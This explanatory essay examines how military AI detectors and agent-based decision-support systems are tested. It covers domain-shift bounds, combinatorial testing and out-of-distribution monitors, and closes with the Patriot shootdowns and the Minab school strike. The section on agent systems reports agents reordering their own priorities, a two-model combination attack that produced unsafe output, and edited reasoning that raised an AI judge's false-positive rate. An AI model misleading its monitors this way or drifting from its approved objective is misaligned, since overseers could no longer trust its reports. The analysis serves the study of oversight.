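Testers can protect a result against some of this by testing each condition separately. Suppose they run 300 clean trials in each of ten conditions. The upper bound is then 1% for each condition, and if all ten bounds hold, no mixture of the ten can push the overall rate above 1%, because an average can't be higher than its highest part. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold at once, the testers need about 530 clean trials in each condition, or 5,300 in total. If they had used the original 3,000 trials on one fixed mix, they could have claimed a rate below 0.1%, but only for that mix.

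Testing by condition therefore supports a somewhat less precise claim, but one that holds even if the enemy changes how often each condition occurs. The claim may still fail if the enemy introduces an eleventh condition that the testers left out.

### A bound on error in new conditions

There is a theorem about how much worse a model can do when conditions change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an object is a launcher. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, it compares two particular sets of conditions instead of averaging over every imaginable world:

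error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

| Term | Meaning | What testers need to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in old conditions | The share of wrong answers on familiar images | Labelled images from the old conditions |
| Divergence | How different the two sets of images look to models of this type | Unlabelled images from both |
| Sampling term | An allowance for estimating the divergence from a limited number of images | The number of images and the complexity of the type of model |
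| λ (lambda) | The lowest combined error, old plus new, that any one model of this type could achieve | Labelled images from both |

Two models of the same type may disagree on a different share of the old images than of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares for any pair of models. Engineers can estimate it roughly by training a separate classifier to tell old images from new. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is probably small. If it separates them perfectly, the divergence may be close to its maximum of 2. The theorem uses half the divergence, so at that maximum it would allow an error rate of 100% and give no protection.

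A detector may still work well when the divergence is large, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error. For example, any decent classifier can tell snowy images from summer ones, but a launcher detector that has learned the shape of the vehicle may work equally well on both.

λ is the term that testers can't measure without labelled data from the new conditions, because it includes the error there. Decoys show why it matters. Suppose 40% of the objects in the old images have launch tubes, and all of these are launchers. The enemy then replaces half of them with decoys that look identical to the camera. The images haven't changed, so the divergence is zero. But any model that gives the right answer for the launchers now gives the wrong one for the decoys, which are 20% of all objects. λ is therefore at least 0.2, and a detector with a 1% error rate in the old conditions could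 be wrong about 21% of the time in the new ones. Collecting a million more unlabelled images would not reveal the problem. Someone has to find out which of the objects are real.

Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct labels to differ little between settings in practice. That is reasonable for their example of a spam filter that moves from one user to another, because most people agree on what spam is. It is less reasonable in war, where an enemy gains by making familiar-looking objects mean something else.

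The sampling term further limits the theorem's practical use. It depends on the VC dimension, a measure of complexity equal to the largest number of examples that models of one type can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 1,000 and a million unlabelled images from each set of conditions, the term is already about 0.68 at 95% confidence. Modern neural networks are far more complex, so the formula can't give a useful limit on the launcher detector's error rate. The theorem is more useful for identifying what evidence a force needs and when it can get it. Unlabelled video from the first flights of a war may be enough to estimate the divergence, but λ can't be estimated until labels are available.

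Even a few labelled images from the new conditions can help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training that gives such images a chosen weight. With a weight of 75%, the contribution of the divergence and λ to the bound drops to a quarter. But the model then relies heavily on a small sample, so the best weight depends on how many new images there are and how different they look.

### Covering combinations of conditions

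Conditions also combine, and a detector that works in snow and under nets separately may fail when snow covers the net. Suppose testers list ten factors for the launcher detector: terrain, season, time of day, weather, altitude, viewing angle, camera, launcher type, cover and nearby vehicles. If each has five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all at one per minute, without a break, would take more than 18 years.

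Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few factors at a time instead of all ten. A small case shows how it works. Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations, but these four tests include every possible pair of levels:

| Test | Light | Ground | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Bare | None |
| 2 | Day | Snow | Net |
| 3 | Night | Bare | Net |
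| 4 | Night | Snow | None |

Night appears with bare ground and with snow, snow appears with and without a net, and so on for every other pair. The saving grows quickly with more factors, because each test of ten factors covers 45 pairs. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives the following ranges for ten factors at five levels. The higher number is the size of the smallest set of tests that mathematicians had found, and the lower number is the size below which they had ruled out any set.

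| What the tests cover | Smallest number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 29–36 |
| Every combination of three | 145–185 |
| Every combination of four | 725–1,245 |
| Every combination of five | 3,625–8,169 |
| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 |

A few dozen well-chosen flights can expose any failure that always occurs when two particular conditions combine, such as fog and a low viewing angle. An unplanned series of flights might never include that combination.

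Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. If the launcher detector fails only when a launcher is under a net in snow at night, it passes all four tests in the small example. With ten factors, there are 15,000 possible combinations of levels from three factors, and 36 tests can include at most 4,320 of them, or 29%.

The seriousness of this gap depends on how many factors a typical failure involves. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) presents evidence from ordinary software. In a web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures, a pair of values caused another 30%, and three or fewer values caused almost 90% in total. Some faults in other software needed four, five or six factors, but Kuhn and colleagues had not found one that needed seven. Testing every pair of values would therefore have caught about 70% of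 the web server's failures, and testing every combination of three would have caught most of the rest.

Learned detectors may not follow this pattern. A programmer's mistake is often in a branch of code that runs only when one or two conditions hold, but a neural network combines thousands of pixel values, so a failure may depend on many small details that no tester would list as factors. Until researchers measure how many factors these detectors' failures usually involve, the figures for web servers are only a rough guide.

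Covering a pair once also proves little about how often the detector fails there. A single success is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. To lower that bound to 10% for every pair, testers would have to run all 36 tests 29 times without a failure, or 1,044 tests. And because the tests include rare combinations as often as common ones, the share that fails isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. Combinatorial testing is good for finding failures, and it should come before the repeated trials that measure how often they occur.

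### Decision-support systems built from AI agents

These methods become harder to apply when the system takes many steps and chooses some of them itself. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined whether established methods could keep such a promise. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They conclude that agents weaken all eight:

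| What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | It devises actions that nobody listed |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | It may gain new ones after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
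| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Agents pass each other free-form text |
| An operator can step in | Its behaviour may be too fast or opaque to follow |

The rule of three depends on the fourth assumption. An agent's steps are not independent trials, because an early mistake can change every later step. Testers therefore have to run the whole task repeatedly, from the same starting memory, and count each complete run as one trial.

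In one scenario that Richard and colleagues use, an agent system maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of ships. It combines data from radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports, and chooses on its own which source to query next. Each new watch of officers inherits the picture from the previous one.

Suppose that at two in the morning the system classifies a weak radar return as a fishing boat. It stores that classification with its observations and requests no more data, because the contact is now marked as identified. The officer who takes over at four sees "fishing boat" and can't tell that the system only inferred it. The system also uses the classification when it interprets the next contact. Nothing prompts a new test, because the software is still the version that the testers approved, but they tested it without these memories. Erasing its memory at every change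 of watch would restore the tested condition, but would also remove much of the reason for having the system.

The testers also have trouble explaining their results. If they add fog to a simulated exercise, the system may consult different sources, so either the fog or the change of sources could make its picture worse. They can record every query and compare many runs, but they can't simply change one condition and hold the inputs constant.

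Testing each agent separately doesn't solve this, because AI models that seem safe alone can produce unsafe output when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two such models, compared with less than 3% when using either one alone. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often military systems would fail this way.

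Richard and colleagues find that the public record can't support a broad claim, such as that the system is reliable in command. It could support narrower ones if the methods mature. For the maritime system, these might be:

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| It works within a stated mission, such as tracking surface ships in one area from listed sources | Scenarios sampled from that mission |
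| It reaches its answers by acceptable steps | Records of which sources it consulted and how it used them |
| It can't take certain actions | Separate software that blocks it from deleting a contact without a new observation |
| Its results vary only within stated limits | Repeated runs from the same starting memory |

The third claim is the easiest to defend, because engineers may be able to verify a simple blocking rule without predicting everything the agent will do. Checking the steps is harder. People can't read thousands of long records, so testers may use another AI model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use AI judges to find cases worth examining, but not rely on them for certification.

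Some evidence can come only from using the system. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the version the testers approved and regularly give it a sample of the live inputs. If the copy and the system in service start giving different answers, memory has probably changed the system's behaviour, and someone can check whether the change is an improvement. Richard and colleagues would also give test evidence an expiry date and make a named authority responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

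The study's conclusions rest mainly on reasoning about how agents work, and it tested no military systems. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The study also leaves out conventional machine learning, such as the launcher detector. A detector that keeps no memory between images and can't choose its own inputs avoids several of the weaknesses in the list, but it becomes exposed to them if an agent decides where to point its camera and what to do with the boxes it draws.

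## Can a system tell when an input is unfamiliar?

Testers cannot measure a detector's error rate in conditions they left out, but this would matter less if the detector abstained, meaning it gave no answer, in those conditions. The software that decides when to abstain, here called a monitor, scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those with scores above a set limit.

A monitor that reliably flagged unfamiliar inputs would weaken the argument that training cannot cover war, because a launcher detector could abstain when it encountered an unknown camouflage net, even if it had never been trained on that net. It would also help supporters of testing enforce an operating envelope during a flight, and show forces that field systems early which images to label first. If monitors often miss unfamiliar inputs, a force has to rely more on limits that do not depend on recognition, such as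 a small search area.

### Confidence and distance

The simplest monitor uses the detector's confidence score. Engineers find the score that 95% of familiar images exceed, and the monitor flags any later input that scores lower. This works only if the detector gives low scores to unfamiliar inputs.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a classifier can recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is how the Air Force's missile detector could be 90% confident and mostly wrong. Suppose a classifier has two classes, launcher and fuel tanker, and separates them by detecting tubes or a smooth tank. A lorry loaded with drainpipes strongly matches the tube pattern, so the raw outputs might be 5 for launcher and 1 for tanker. After rescaling, the launcher score is e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or 98%. This score only compares launchers with tankers, and the classifier has no output for "neither".

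Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a similar example of a model trained on cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog as a truck. They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based monitors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These monitors also tend to flag images of two known objects as unfamiliar, because the model splits its score between the two labels.

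A distance monitor uses the features that a neural network computes just before its final decision. It stores each training image's features as a list of numbers, measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest stored ones, and flags the image if the distance is too large. This assumes that unfamiliar objects have features far from those of familiar ones. But a network mainly learns features that separate the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A distance monitor ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

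The features may also describe the vehicle's surroundings instead of the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles in a set of radar images. A network trained on what remained still identified the correct vehicle type, out of 40, 63% of the time. A monitor that uses features like these might accept a new vehicle as familiar because the field around it is familiar.

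### Disagreement and prediction sets

Engineers can also train several copies of a detector from different random starting points and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This assumes that the copies agree only where the training data determine the answer. The curves through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) predict 9, 15 and 3 at x = 3, so copies that learned different curves would disagree there. But if training leads every copy to the same simple curve, they will all predict 9, whether or not it is right. Five launcher detectors trained on the same ploughed fields can likewise make the same mistake. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though the world contains just as many unfamiliar objects as before.

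Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. Suppose engineers will accept a miss rate of at most 10%:

1. They collect 99 labelled images that the model has not trained on.
2. They score each image as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so bad answers get high scores.
3. They sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
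4. For a new image, they keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the model gives an image 55% for launcher, 40% for tanker and 5% for bus, the set is "launcher or tanker". A weapon could hold fire unless the set contains only "launcher". The guarantee depends on the new image's score being equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, which gives it at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same reasoning to set alerts at a chosen miss rate.

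The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new images was equally likely. An enemy who changes its disguises after engineers collect the 99 images breaks this assumption. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a correction that gives more weight to the old images most typical of the new conditions. This requires engineers to know how much more common each kind of image has become, and no weighting helps with a camouflage net that appears in none of the 99. The correction also assumes that the correct label for a given appearance stays the same, which is false if the enemy introduces inflatable launchers that look like real ones.

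Adding a class for "anything else" seems simpler, but a model can still mistake unfamiliar objects for known ones. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. In another experiment, they trained a model to give uncertain answers on a wide range of unrelated images. This generally improved detection of unfamiliar classes, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known objects by more than 10%. A launcher detector trained this way might abstain more often on decoys but recognize fewer real launchers in snow.

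### What can be learned from familiar examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any method could succeed if it learns only from familiar examples. They call detection learnable if a single method gets ever closer to the best result its type of model allows as the number of familiar examples grows. It must do so for every kind of unfamiliar input within a stated range. Their answer depends on that range:

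| Unfamiliar inputs that may occur | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Anything, including inputs identical to familiar ones | No |
| Anything that does not overlap with familiar inputs | For standard neural networks, only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| Only inputs that differ from all familiar ones by a minimum amount | Yes, with a suitable model and some further conditions |

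When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best rule for telling them apart depends on how many of each appear. Suppose the training images include real launchers under nets, and the enemy brings out netted decoys that look identical. If 20 launchers and 5 decoys appear, the best rule accepts all 25 as familiar and makes 5 mistakes. If 20 launchers and 80 decoys appear, the best rule flags all 100 as unfamiliar and makes 20 mistakes. Engineers cannot learn which rule to use from the training images, because those images contain no decoys.

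The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for that to help much in practice. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits. The condition that unfamiliar inputs differ from the training images by some minimum amount is more useful, and it explains why monitors can do well on inputs that look nothing like those images. Fang and colleagues warn that detection may not be learnable when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training images, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

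Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a looser definition of learnability that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples needed. They proved that even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But they also found more cases in which detection can be learned, and they suggest that practical monitors may work because real data often have helpful properties.

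An enemy has reason to remove those properties. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that every monitor has some collection of unfamiliar inputs on which it does no better than guessing. Like Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, this result does not show how often a real enemy would succeed.

### Tests on radar images

The most relevant military test comes from US Navy and Air Force researchers. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognize ten types of vehicle, most of them military, from simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They added a distance monitor, set to flag about 1% of images like these, and studied four of the networks closely on other images:

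| Images | Flagged | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The monitor flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones from similar angles, although the networks made fewer mistakes on the simulated ones. On the real images, the most accurate of the four networks made 172 errors in 1,345 answers. The monitor flagged 96 of these errors, but it also flagged 336 correct answers. All four networks were less accurate on the flagged real images than on the others, so the flags did provide some information. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for measuring whether a model can do its job. They report in detail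 on only one kind of monitor and one small type of network, though a second distance measure gave similar results.

Shaya tested how well a network identifies vehicles from an angle missing from its reference images. The network was trained on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle taken at 15 degrees, and of 30 of those types at 60 degrees as well. When shown the other ten types at 60 degrees, it identified 9% correctly and misidentified almost 90% as one of the 30. When trained without any 60-degree images, it identified 22% correctly. The network had apparently learned to treat the 60-degree view as a sign of the 30 types. Shaya did not measure confidence scores, and rejecting low-confidence answers might have prevented some of these errors.

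Shaya proposes a remedy that does not depend on the network. A radar system normally records its own viewing angle, so simple software can compare this with the angles in the reference images and send the new image to an analyst if the gap is large. Like limits on place and time, this check relies on a simple instrument, so it would not help with a new kind of net.

### Similar objects and missing boxes

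Results on everyday photographs fit the theory. A monitor in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), set to accept 95% of familiar ImageNet images, also accepted 18% of pictures of textures and 61% of unfamiliar objects similar to the known ones. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a set of 655 unfamiliar images close to the training classes, the best method accepts 65%. A new launcher will usually look more like a known truck than like a texture, so the higher figures are probably a better guide to how a monitor would perform in war.

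A monitor attached to an object detector can also miss unfamiliar objects because it usually checks only the boxes that the detector draws. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that detectors ignored most unknown objects in civilian photographs. Detectors with monitors flagged as unknown about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled known classes, and only 3% to 9% of those that differed most. The very different objects should be easy to flag, but detectors seldom draw boxes around them, so the monitors seldom check them.

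Ranasinghe and colleagues saw something similar with novel military vehicles. Their detector located the vehicles but gave them confidence scores of a few hundredths or thousandths, which an ordinary threshold would discard. They avoided this by having it search for any "vehicle". On a battlefield, that search would also draw a box around every car.

### Abstaining on a new street

*An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (Padmanaban and Feng, 2026) tests a confidence threshold on ordinary traffic. The software sorts vehicles that overtake cyclists into six types, and labels a vehicle "unknown" when its top score is below 0.60. Padmanaban and Feng tested it on 3,805 vehicles on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where some of the training images also came from, and on 311 vehicles filmed elsewhere.

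The software's abstention rate changed most for minivans, rising from 2.4% in Ann Arbor to 25% at the new sites. Padmanaban and Feng take this as a sign that the threshold worked as intended, by labeling uncertain cases "unknown" instead of giving them a wrong label. All nine vehicles the software called minivans at the new sites were minivans, but it identified only nine of the 16 there, or 56%, compared with 91% in Ann Arbor.

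The percentages come from small numbers, though: three abstentions among 126 minivans, and four among 16. Wrong labels for minivans also became more common, rising from eight in 126 (6%) to three in 16 (19%). The results for all six types show the same pattern:

| Answer | Ann Arbor | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.8% | 88.7% |
| "Unknown" | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Wrong label | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Abstentions and wrong labels both nearly doubled. The threshold caught about half of the additional failures and let the rest through as ordinary answers. A traffic researcher can tolerate this, since a missing minivan only slightly distorts a count. For an armed drone, the rise in wrong labels matters more, because each one looks like a normal identification. The vehicles were also familiar types seen from a new place, and none was disguised.

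### Nine true flags and 500 false ones

Even a good monitor produces mostly false flags when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose a detector draws boxes around 10,000 objects, ten of them unfamiliar. A monitor that flags 90% of the unfamiliar objects and 5% of the familiar ones will produce nine correct flags and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each flag will need more than four hours to check them all, and may well stop looking carefully before then.

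A 90% detection rate is generous, since the best method on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* catches 35% of unfamiliar images at the same 5% false-flag rate. A monitor that did equally well here would catch three or four of the ten novel objects and still raise 500 false flags. Engineers could reduce the false flags by raising the limit, but the monitor would then miss more novel objects.

Flags become more useful as novel objects become more common. For the original monitor:

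| Novel objects in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The total number of flags can show that conditions have changed even when individual flags are unreliable. With no novel objects, the monitor would raise about 500 flags, and the total would usually fall within about 45 of that if the detections were independent. With 100 novel objects, it would raise about 585, enough to suggest a change. With only ten, it would raise about 509, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Fog would also increase the total, so someone would have to look at the images to find the cause. Counting flags is better suited to detecting a slow change across a whole campaign than to catching the first decoy of a war.

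### What a system can do after a flag

Detecting an unfamiliar input helps only if the system then does something sensible. The main options need different things to work:

| Action | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an operator | A radio link, time, and information the model lacks | Jamming, or an operator worn down by false flags |
| Use another sensor | A sensor to which the object looks familiar | The same disguise works on both |
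| Hold fire | Time to wait | The object is an attacking missile |
| Return to base | Fuel and navigation | The enemy repeats whatever sent the drone home |

An enemy can also exploit abstention. If an armed drone holds fire whenever it sees unfamiliar paint, a crew can protect its launcher by repainting it. The launcher is then about as safe as if the detector had missed it, though holding fire is likely to mean fewer civilians killed by mistake. A force may reasonably accept that trade-off over a town but be less willing to when the launcher is firing at its aircraft.

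Missile defence is the hardest case. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and an operator who takes 20 seconds to answer uses up much of that time. Holding fire is also a decision with consequences. Let p be the probability that the unfamiliar object is a missile, H the harm if it hits the ship, and W the harm of firing at something else. Firing causes less expected harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, or:

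p > W / (H + W)

If a hit is 200 times as bad as a wasted interceptor, the ship should fire when p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If the object might instead be an airliner with as many people aboard as the ship, H and W are about equal, and the threshold rises to 50%. The formula applies only if the interceptor works and the crew can estimate p, which is hard when the object is unlike any in the training data.

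A ship's gun can sometimes respond to an unfamiliar object without recognising it, because radar measures speed, height and course directly. An object skimming the sea towards the ship at 300 metres per second is almost certainly a threat, even if the classifier was not trained on its type, so the best fallback may be a simple rule to fire. For an armed drone searching for trucks, the best fallback would more often be to hold fire, because speed and course do little to identify a parked truck.

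When surveillance software abstains, an analyst usually has to spend time examining the image. The drone keeps the image, so this can wait, and the image may show a new type of launcher, which intelligence staff want to find. The consequences are more serious if a pilot is waiting to hear whether the area is clear. If the software leaves out objects it cannot identify, the pilot's map looks the same as if no launcher were there, so the display has to show where the software abstained.

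## Do human checks catch the errors?

A person who receives a flagged image or must approve a strike can stop a machine's mistake only by noticing it. In 2003 a Patriot air-defence crew had about a minute to notice that their software had mistaken a British jet for a missile. An analyst recognised a building in Minab, Iran, as a school almost seven years before a missile destroyed it in February 2026, but the US military never corrected its record of the building.

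### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In 2003 it classified objects by rules that engineers had written, not by machine learning. The software compared each radar track's speed, height and path with stored criteria. It also checked whether the object had answered an electronic query, as friendly aircraft should.

On the night of 22–23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found the criteria for this class too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use. The Tornado did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe query, probably because its identification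 equipment had failed. The Patriot crew also had no direct link to their headquarters, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew's screen showed a missile heading towards them. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and their exercises had covered generic threats but not false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile.

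On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the software reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness, meaning only to prepare for a decision. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot largely a success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With up to 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

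Suppose the software recognises every missile but mistakes one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about four false warnings. If the enemy fires 900 missiles, fewer than 1% of all warnings are false, and a crew that trusts every warning will nearly always be right. If the enemy fires nine, about 31% of warnings are false. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the habit of trusting it is much more dangerous in the second. Patriot crews had trained for heavy missile attacks that never came.

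The board recommended giving operators more control, improving identification and sharing more information between batteries and other radars. Exercises before the war had shown that the identification equipment worked poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Investigators could at least read Patriot's criteria and explain why a descending jet met them. A learned detector has no such list of criteria, so a crew would depend even more on records of its past failures to know when to distrust it.

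### Maven as a targeting platform

The Maven Smart System covers far more of the targeting work than Patriot's software did. According to CSIS, Central Command's version displayed data from 179 sources on a single map in 2024. Computer vision puts yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts can validate or reject the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available weapons by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Staff previously transferred this information manually between eight or nine systems.

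In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, says that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour. This is possible only if commanders let staff use the time saved for checking.

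The number of targets limits how much checking is possible. If 20 people are on duty around the clock, they have 480 working hours a day, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. With 2,000 people on duty, they would have 48 hours for each target. These figures are only illustrative, because Central Command's staffing in the Iran war is not public and analysts prepare most fixed targets long before a war.

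### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. The school's watchtowers were gone, and it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls.

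The missile hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, as parents arrived to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian deaths, reached the same figures by identifying victims by name. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168, and Iranian state media reported 168.

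In March, people briefed on a preliminary military investigation told The New York Times that the United States was responsible. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted this. Senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the full report until after the November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story that DeCamp relays in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). By early December, the Pentagon still did not appear to have published it. The public therefore knows about the internal causes mostly from anonymous officials, whose accounts do not fully agree.

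### How the error survived

The New York Times reported that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as military. But in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one official said the building was on an approved target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area, but could not say whether officials had confused the two.

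In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets did not know about it.

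The age of the data might still have prompted someone to look again. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). They also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the database. That detection may be another description of the analyst's 2019 note, or it may be a second missed chance.

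Two further checks might have caught the error. One is target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that examines the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. The other is an assessment by specialists in civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Defense Secretary Hegseth had sharply reduced the office responsible for civilian protection. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike.

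The UN mission judged that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and committed a war crime, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not gone astray on its way to the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

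### Did Maven contribute?

In March investigators looked at whether AI models or other data tools were to blame for the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base would have been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that people had missed the changes in the satellite images.

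According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg in September that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

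Both accounts could be true. People left the wrong label in the database, which fits what officials said in March. If Maven then used that label to recommend the site, the software did not cause the original error but may have made it harder to catch. An old database entry looks like the result of a fresh analysis when it appears in a ranked list of targets, so people have less reason to question its age. The accounts still conflict on how important Maven was, and there is no good way to settle that without the Pentagon's report.

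Accounts also differ on what Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account establishes whether Claude processed the record of the school.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The findings were still secret, so he was giving his own assessment. Even if he is right, automation bias could have influenced that decision.

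### Why a perfect detector would not have corrected the record

The error in Minab was about what a building was used for, and image detectors don't usually classify buildings by use. Even a perfect detector could only have drawn a correct box around the building.

A more ambitious system could look for signs of a school, such as the sports field and painted walls, or compare new images with old ones, and it might well have flagged this site. But the military already had the analyst's correct identification in 2019, and that did not change the target database. Even a perfect detector would not have changed it if the detector's output had gone into the same unconnected tool.

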